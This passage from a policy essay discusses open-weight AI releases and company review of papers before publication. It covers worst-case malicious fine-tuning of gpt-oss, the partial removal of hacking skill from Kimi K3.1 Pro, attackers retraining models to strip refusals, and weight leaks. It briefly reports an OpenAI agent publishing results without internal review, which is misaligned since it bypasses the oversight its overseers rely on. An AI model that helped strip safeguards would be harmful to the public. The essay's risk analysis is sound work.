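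| Result | About level with o3 on SecureBio's tests; one point ahead of it on one of OpenAI's and behind on the others | Below o3 on the challenges; no model completed a network without hints |

The biology version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

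The hacking version improved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and the retrained model didn't try the browser in 74 percent of attempts. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

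OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. The open-weight comparison models did not get the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so the study understates what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk.

The evidence on absolute risk is weaker. The researchers acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model roughly level with o3 in biology may not have been far below the High threshold.

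OpenAI showed an early draft to outside reviewers, including METR (2025), which examined the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols and a new test of that skill using material the model could not have seen online. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the model did not reach High even after the malicious training, and the company released it.

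This is the right kind of test for an open-weight release, but the "worst case" is the worst that OpenAI could produce in mid-2025, and people can apply later methods to the same weights indefinitely. In practice most attackers will move on to stronger open-weight models. This limits the danger from gpt-oss, but only because other developers keep releasing such models.

### Later open-weight releases

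None of the large open-weight releases of autumn 2026 seems to have come with a published equivalent. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. It doesn't mention any attempt to train those safeguards away. Meta released the weights before its full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". That order would be tolerable for a hosted model, but once the weights are public, a reader who finds a serious problem in the report can't do much about it.

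When Amazon (2026) presented its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it focused mainly on coding ability, speed, cost and customers' control over their own AI.

A worst-case test is expensive. OpenAI could use its own best training system, but a smaller developer may not have a comparable one. Developers also have little commercial reason to run the test, because a bad result would force them to either cancel the release or explain why they went ahead. Moonshot AI published something closer to a worst-case test than Meta did.

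### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

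Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to measure the effect. It gave the model the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and allowed three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
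| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The score for Kimi K3 comes from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points on its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The share of flaws that the model failed to exploit doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this is the same modest change expressed in a way that sounds better.

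Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own safeguard look weak. It is also a partial worst-case test, because the version with the material left in shows roughly what an attacker could regain by training the model on similar material. That estimate is probably low, because Moonshot did not train that version to hack as well as possible, and a test on which a model already scores 90.5 percent can't show much further improvement.

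Removing hazardous training data should in principle give longer-lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that small models trained without hazardous biology texts resisted a good deal of later training on such material, although they could still use it when it was in the prompt. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss when it roughly halved several sets of biology-related data. The model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on the full sets. Hacking may be even harder to leave out, since so much of it is ordinary programming skill.

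Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, though neither model completed the hardest network. Even with the security material removed, Moonshot's release gave everyone an ability that Anthropic had tried to limit to defenders by reserving Mythos 5 for vetted users.

### What a 12-day interval can reveal

Moonshot had left a similar gap in July, when it opened Kimi K3 to users on the 16th and promised the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

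The institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never gained full control, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

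A week is enough to get a rough idea of a model's abilities. The institutes' results were rough because Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, and because their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot then released the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 came too late to affect the release.

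Twelve days of public use reveal much less about misuse. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming has good reason to wait for them instead of using a service that Moonshot can monitor. Seeing little misuse during that period is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. Early users of a closed model also find holes in the safeguards that the developer can repair, but those repairs matter less when anyone will soon be able to remove the safeguards.

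Users of the hosted service can't run the most important test either, which is to retrain the model, because that requires the weights or a special arrangement with the developer. Moonshot could make better use of the time before it releases the weights by letting a few outside evaluators fine-tune the model on its servers. It could announce beforehand what result would stop the release, and set the release date only after seeing the results.

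### The leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

The evaluators should work on the developer's servers because weights tend to leak once outsiders have them. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI announced that it was giving researchers the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing them publicly. The weights leaked during this research stage, before the company published them on 22 August. The leak did the company little harm because it was about to publish the weights anyway, but it could no longer have kept them private if the researchers had found a serious problem.

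Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied, under a license that barred commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take down copies, with limited success. In March, researchers at Stanford showed how cheaply people could adapt the weights by training the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600.

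Meta had checked who its users were but could not control what they did with the weights. Any limited release that hands over weights has this weakness, because one careless or dishonest recipient among hundreds can leak them.

No disaster followed either leak. This is some evidence that LLaMA added little risk of catastrophe in 2023, but it offers little reassurance about a model that can attack a simulated corporate network. Meta seems to have concluded that open release was acceptable, since it published the weights of Llama 2 that July and allowed most companies to use them commercially.

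### The case for open weights

Some research requires access to a model's weights, such as studying what happens inside the model or testing whether its safeguards survive retraining. Open weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, while a company may update or retire a hosted model at any time. Researchers using open weights don't need the developer's permission to publish unflattering results, whereas Anthropic could redact its outside evaluators' evidence.

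Privacy is another strong reason to release weights openly. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential files to anyone. This is becoming practical for fairly capable models. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers.

Local copies also protect users from decisions made elsewhere, such as the order that took Fable 5 offline. A company or foreign government that depends on an American model has to consider that this could happen again, unless it already holds a copy of the weights.

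Open weights help competition too. Several firms can host the same model and compete on price, and a startup can build on it without paying a rival to train one. Users can also change how a model behaves. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that Chinese censorship had led it to avoid. Wallace and colleagues cite the retrained model as an example of people removing a developer's restrictions. An attacker can remove a safeguard with much the same technique that Perplexity used to remove censorship.

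These benefits don't reach everyone. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out that an openly licensed model can still be useless to people who lack the data, computers or expertise to run it. This is a reason to invest in those resources, but a weak argument for withholding the weights.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), an influential defense of openness, argues that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what already exists. Showing that an open model can explain how to commit a crime isn't enough if a search engine can explain it too. The paper proposes that a risk assessment should describe the threat, the existing danger and the existing defenses, then show what the open model adds, how easily people could defend against it and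 what remains uncertain. It finds that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was not good enough to determine the marginal risk.

Their framework doesn't always support release. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, but the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Open image generators had made these images easier to produce, and victims had few ways to defend against them.

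### The case for withholding the strongest models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept most of these benefits. But in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they argue that some models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, mainly because nobody can take the weights back if a danger appears later. They also doubt that openness helps defenders as reliably as it does with ordinary software. A software maker can fix a reported flaw, but society can't patch human biology in the same way. They recommend that developers test how dangerous a model becomes after fine-tuning and, where necessary, pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as outside audits and special access for researchers.

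The two groups disagree less than the public debate suggests. Neither wants to publish everything or to ban open weights, and both want better risk assessments. They disagree partly about facts, and events since 2023 have provided some evidence about those.

Seger and colleagues were too hopeful about the alternatives to open release. Outside researchers who didn't maintain open-source software had to wait six months to apply for a Mythos model, and even well-connected evaluators often get only a few days with a new model. Companies could offer much better access, but until they do, withholding weights greatly hinders researchers.

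The judgment that open weights posed a low marginal risk for hacking made sense in 2024, but it doesn't fit a model that writes working exploits for 81 percent of the flaws in a test. How much risk Kimi K3.1 Pro added depends on what one compares it with. According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release by arguing that the model was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models come with filters, and their developers can ban users, so the fair comparison is with the help an attacker can actually get from a closed model despite its safeguards. Kimi added a lot of risk if those safeguards hold, but much less if attackers routinely get past them.

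The increase looks smaller when compared with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, because attackers could already download it. This is a problem with using marginal risk as a standard for release, because small increases can add up. If ten developers in turn each beat the best open model by four points, the tenth will be 40 points ahead of where the first began, and all ten can truthfully say they added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer also needs a fixed limit, because the comparison alone gives it no point at which to stop.

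Better evidence would not settle everything, because the groups also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose that delaying a model for a month forgoes one unit of benefit and has a 2 percent chance of revealing a danger that would do 100 units of harm. The delay saves two units on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is half a percent, the delay saves only half a unit and is not worthwhile. Experiments can narrow down the probability, but people would still have to decide how many units to assign to a hospital's privacy, a dissident's uncensored model or a small risk of mass death, and whether a few companies should make that decision.

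For most models, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict them, because openness has real benefits and the danger is usually speculative. The burden should shift to the developer once attackers can alter the model to do serious harm that people could not readily do before. According to Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro meets that condition for hacking, and the company's evidence was too weak to justify publishing the weights on a date it had fixed in advance.

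Meta already splits its models in a similar way. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open but wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). However, one company's restraint can only delay open access, since another developer may soon publish an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends pairing openness with public investment in preparedness. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. If they are right, a delay is most useful if people use it to fix software, improve screening for dangerous biological orders and prepare for a model that nobody will be able to withdraw.

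## Company review of research papers before publication

Many AI companies review their employees' papers before publication, separately from any decision to release a model. They do so because a published method is as hard to take back as released model weights, since competitors and attackers can keep using it even if the company deletes the paper.

Companies have published long documents about how they decide whether to release models but have disclosed much less about how they review papers before publication. Most of what outsiders know comes from disputes, leaked messages and former employees. The known cases are probably worse than average, because papers that pass review without trouble rarely make the news.

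### From draft to decision

Google's process is the best known because its staff and managers argued about it publicly in December 2020. Google researchers submitted drafts to an internal approval system before sending them to a conference or journal. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the company required two weeks for this review. Reviewers had traditionally looked for trade secrets and other confidential material. In the same month, Reuters reported from internal documents that Google had added a check for sensitive topics. Researchers who wanted to study subjects such as face analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or politics, first had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams.

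Reviewers can approve a draft, ask for changes, delay it or stop it. The changes may remove a technical detail or alter the paper's message. According to Reuters, a senior Google manager told one paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A company may also let a paper appear without its employees' names, which distances the company from the paper but does not remove any dangerous method it describes.

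An author who disagrees with a review decision usually has to persuade more senior managers at the same company. None of the disputes described below seems to have gone to an independent body.

Company review relies on authors to submit their work. In 2026, an OpenAI agent posted its results to a public code repository without submitting them for review.

### Four reasons to hold back a paper

A company may restrict a paper because it would help attackers, contains mistakes, would help competitors or would make the company look bad, and each concern calls for a different restriction.

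| Purpose | What a reviewer needs to find out | Restriction that fits | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Whether attackers would gain more than defenders | Withhold the dangerous details and warn the people who can fix the problem | When the defenses are in place |
| Catching errors | Whether the results are right and the claims match them | Correct the paper | When the authors have fixed it |
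| Protecting trade secrets | Whether a competitor could copy something valuable | Delay the paper or leave out the valuable part | When competitors have caught up or the secret has lost its value |
| Protecting reputation | Whether the paper would embarrass the company | Publish a reply alongside it | There is little case for starting |

One paper can raise several of these concerns. A paper on a new training method might help both a competitor and a criminal, and it may also contain mistakes. But fear of misuse doesn't justify withholding a chart in which a competitor's model scores higher, nor does protecting trade secrets justify softening a paragraph about bias.

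### When a paper helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out how to judge whether publishing a piece of research would prevent more misuse than it caused. They start with what would happen without the paper. If attackers would soon discover the method themselves, or get it from one another, publication helps them little. Attackers also have to notice the paper, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. A paper that comes with working code is much easier for them to use than one that only describes an idea.

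Publishing a method most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

| Out of 100 attackers of each kind | Could use the method if published | Would have it anyway | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Skilled criminals | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Intelligence agencies | 95 | 90 | 5 |

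Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that companies consider all the likely attackers, because a company that thinks only about intelligence agencies will wrongly conclude that secrecy is pointless.

The same considerations apply to defenders. A paper can warn them of a danger or suggest a solution, but only if they didn't already know. It also helps only if a solution exists, enough people are working on it and there is a practical way to get it to everyone who needs it. Software usually does well on these points. A maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, so publishing a flaw after a short delay tends to improve security.

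In some other fields, publishing a weakness helps defenders less than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace every affected building's lock system. The design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country make a bomb but wouldn't help its neighbor build a better shelter. Much AI misuse is closer to these cases than to software, because it exploits social habits. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software patch can fix.

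Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publication in computer security. They did not conclude that researchers should publish less overall. Their analysis deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of open research.

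When deciding whether to publish, Shevlane and Dafoe think, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that a paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. Their principle is right, but it is easier to follow when the groups can talk to each other.

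The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, dealt with procedure in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made six recommendations:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers.
- They should make it normal to discuss the harm that could follow from it.
- Research leaders should consider possible harm earlier in a project.
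- They should commend staff who point it out.
- Conferences and journals should make it part of peer review.
- They should create a separate process for judging papers by their risks.

Starting review early is probably the most useful advice for companies. If a reviewer first raises misuse when a paper is finished, the author has already spent a year on it and needs the publication. At the start, the team could still choose a safer version of the project or agree on which parts to keep private. But early review also lets managers stop inconvenient research before a paper is written, when nobody will notice.

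### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced an unusually serious version of this decision in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that both posted on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

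They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

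Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports withholding the methods. Publishing them would most help attackers who could carry out a mathematical attack but lack a model able to discover it. Defenders don't need the methods, because the replacement already exists and they can install it without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old system. The companies could therefore give defenders most of the benefit of publication by announcing that the problem exists.

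Getting the replacement to everyone is much harder. Two of the richest technology companies expect to need months, so a hospital or a small bank may well need years. This delay is a reason to keep the methods private for longer than the few weeks a software patch usually requires.

However, secrecy may not last that long. Two companies found such weaknesses independently at about the same time, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States also do this research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right, so the companies shouldn't count on being the only ones who know about the weaknesses.

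Withholding a paper would achieve little if customers could ask a model to rediscover the paper's contents. Both companies therefore said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. As models improve at research, a company that wants to keep a method private will increasingly have to restrict its models as well as its papers.

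The decision not to name the algorithms is harder to judge. Naming them would help a bank decide which systems to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to point their own models. Outsiders can't weigh these effects without knowing how widely the algorithms are used and how hard the attack is. Official notices don't settle the question. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts two from 2 December, a joint statement in which three federal agencies found no immediate and widespread threat and a notice in which the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026)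 likewise took the joint statement as a strong sign that disaster was not imminent.

The basic claim has some independent support. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The two companies did several things the Partnership on AI recommended. They deliberately tested their models for cryptographic ability, so they could consider the consequences before they had a result. They also acted together, which removed the temptation to publish first on the grounds that the other soon would. But they consulted government officials instead of setting up the separate scientific review that the Partnership wanted, and the National Security Agency may have its own uses for a way to break codes.

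The companies also gave no date or condition for publishing the methods. For example, they could promise to publish them once the most important public systems had moved to the new standards, or to ask a panel of cryptographers to reconsider the decision every six months. Without such a commitment, a sensible delay could become permanent by default.

### Errors in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, all from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two failed because they relied on a construction from it.

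Three out of 722 is about 0.4 percent, which is a good record for unreviewed manuscripts, but it is only a minimum because readers had had less than a day with them. The case also shows that when manuscripts are published in bulk, one mistake can spread to every manuscript that builds on it. A reviewer who checked a random sample could easily miss such a mistake, so it makes more sense to start with the results that the largest number of other papers depend on.

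The model's progress had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, OpenAI said it was working with an independent group of that name, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to guide how it reviewed and communicated the results. It drew on the group's recommendations for the October publication. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also said it had set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and promised better citations and clearer explanations in future.

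Publishing quickly and correcting errors in public is a reasonable policy for mathematics, because a wrong proof rarely hurts anyone and other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. This would be a poor policy for a paper on drug doses or on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, because people might act on a mistake before anyone corrected it.

Publishing quickly shifts the work of checking papers onto readers. If one specialist spent 20 hours on each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14,400 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, wrote in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code. That leaves roughly 400 for people to read, and a machine check doesn't show whether a paper credits earlier work properly.

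OpenAI published these results quickly, only 39 days after it began training the model on 28 August. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that researchers objected to its keeping the model closed. The papers contain the model's answers but don't explain how OpenAI built it. Publishing them gave mathematicians something valuable and advertised the model, while revealing little that would help competitors catch up. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a paper that did help them.

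### Trade secrets and the embargo at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind was reported to be holding back papers that could help competitors. The Financial Times broke the story on 1 April, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the report as saying that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

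Google had an obvious reason to review papers before publication. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build GPT. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

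Six months is a long time to keep a commercial secret in AI, though fairly modest by the standards of most industries, where companies may never publish their methods. AI competitors are close enough behind that they may have found something equivalent by the time an embargo ends. A paper published after the embargo will still give its authors credit, but it will have lost much of its value to other researchers.

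Some of the blocked papers are harder to explain as trade secrets. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, and that it blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says these flaws included weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competitors would learn very little about how Gemini works from an unfavorable comparison, but customers would learn something useful.

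DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed, but said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The Financial Times also cited a person close to DeepMind who denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

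These accounts may partly describe the same events. An author might well feel blocked while waiting for OpenAI to fix a flaw, even if the wait was justified. If the delay was only for repairs, the paper should appear soon after they are finished. DeepMind could have answered the charge by listing papers it had delayed for this reason and later published.

### Papers that might embarrass the company

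The most famous dispute over publication review was about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2020 paper that revealed no secrets. Timnit Gebru, one of the leaders of Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues. It criticized the race to build ever-larger language models, which Google was building itself. It discussed the energy the models used, the prejudices they learned from internet text and people's tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding.

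Google approved the paper internally in October, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November, Google's managers told the authors who worked there to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet this and other conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her.

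Dean defended the decision in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the draft only a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He also thought the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased.

Colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced such standards. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

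Dean's complaints may have been fair, since outside reviewers often ask authors to cite more of the literature. But authors can add missing references in an afternoon, and the conference would have allowed revisions. Telling people to withdraw a paper is an extreme response to a fault so easy to correct. Google's treatment of the paper therefore fits a concern for reputation better than one for accuracy, although it doesn't prove what any individual manager was thinking.

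In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar conflict at OpenAI, where four people close to the matter said the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and wrote in a farewell message about the tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He went on to work at METR.

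OpenAI denied narrowing the team's work and said it had only expanded the scope, a response repeated in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). WIRED also described an internal message in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that a company that brings AI into the world should take responsibility for the results and build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

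Kwon's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify publishing less, because people outside OpenAI could also work on solutions if they knew about the problem. The reporting lines are also concerning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the company's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, who ran its global affairs and was known for managing political damage. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may be accurate, but readers would trust it more easily if the same team could also publish bad news without going through an executive whose job is to protect the company's standing.

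When Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He also thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules. His account suggests that review can become too restrictive without anyone intending to censor a paper. If five departments each have good reasons to object to one draft in ten, and their objections are independent, about 41 percent of drafts will meet at least one objection.

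### What academic authors can do that employees can't

At a university, the authors normally decide what to submit, where and when. Specialists from other institutions comment on the paper, and an editor or conference committee accepts or rejects it. The university may check that experiments on people were ethical, but it rarely has a say in the conclusions.

Journals frequently reject papers, often harshly and for bad reasons, but an academic can revise a rejected paper and submit it to another journal, or post it online. An employee whose company rejects a paper usually has nowhere else to take it, because the company controls the data and the employee has agreed to keep company information confidential. Gebru's paper could still be published partly because two of its authors worked at a university.

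Journals also keep reviewers anonymous, so Google's refusal to name its reviewers was not strange in itself. But an academic author receives the comments in writing and can answer them, and the reviewers don't usually work for the author's boss. Journal reviewers may have other conflicts of interest, such as a competing theory or a grudge, but these vary between reviewers, while a company's reviewers all share an interest in the company's success.

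Employees may also be unable to explain publicly why a paper never appeared. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes a dispute at DeepMind's London office over contracts that forbid staff to criticize the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and one told The Washington Post that it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's response that it does not pursue former employees and that recent recruits sign different terms. Staff with older contracts want the same change.

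Academic reviewers are unpaid, can take months and miss many mistakes. They mostly judge whether a paper is correct and interesting, and may know nothing about how a criminal would use it. Company reviewers can sometimes do better because they can inspect the underlying data and consult security staff.

Biology offers an example of outside review for misuse. In 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The board reconsidered the following spring, after seeing revised papers and new information, and the journals published both papers in full. People still disagree about whether that was wise. But the board had no product to protect, and it gave its reasons publicly, so critics could respond to them.

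AI companies could limit their review to dangerous details and trade secrets, using published criteria and a fixed deadline, and leave the quality of the work to outside reviewers. An author could appeal a decision to someone outside the product and communications teams. Under these rules, Google could still have sent Gebru its criticisms of her paper, but the conference would have decided whether they mattered.

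### What the restrictions cost

Withholding papers also hurts researchers outside the company. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that scientists in many fields would have less access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that the company would publish something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold may not be the best example, because the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI and a protein model reveals little about Gemini. Her concern applies better to a future advance as important as the transformer, which could go unpublished for years without outsiders knowing about it.

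When a company blocks a paper, the loss depends on whether anyone else can do the same research. Several laboratories may discover the same training method, so hiding it mostly causes delay and duplicated work. But only OpenAI has the full records of how people use ChatGPT, so if it blocks a paper on what those records show about jobs, no university can repeat the study.

Publication restrictions may also cause companies to lose researchers who want to publish. One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that DeepMind's restrictions were a direct reason for some people to leave. These statements don't show how many people left for this reason.

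*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, observed that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

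The data can't show that the rules caused the decline, because any of several other factors could have driven people away even without embargoes. DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and shifted toward commercial products over the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from competitors, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) also reported missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and models that no longer matched the best American ones.

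The ratio alone is also ambiguous. If a company goes from 120 hires and 10 departures to 20 hires and 10 departures, its ratio falls from 12 to 2 even though it loses no more people than before. Zeki used public information, so it may have missed some staff.

Where people went after leaving DeepMind counts somewhat against the theory that they left because of limits on publishing. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, both of which also keep much of their research private. People who cared most about publishing would more likely have gone to a university. The theory gets some support from the fact that DeepMind lost ground in language models, where the embargo applied, while gaining in machine learning for science. But competitors also pay the most for work on language models, which could explain the same pattern.

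DeepMind could use its own records to test whether its publication restrictions led researchers to leave. It could compare the departure rate of researchers whose papers were delayed or stopped with that of similar colleagues whose papers were approved. The comparison could still mislead, because the researchers with the most sensitive papers are probably also the ones competitors most want to hire. On the public evidence, the restrictions probably contributed to some departures but were not the main cause.

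### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A company that withholds a paper can nearly always cite safety as a reason, and the claim will often be partly true, because a new way to make models more capable could help attackers as well as competitors. Outsiders can't read the paper, so they have to judge the claim by how the company behaves.

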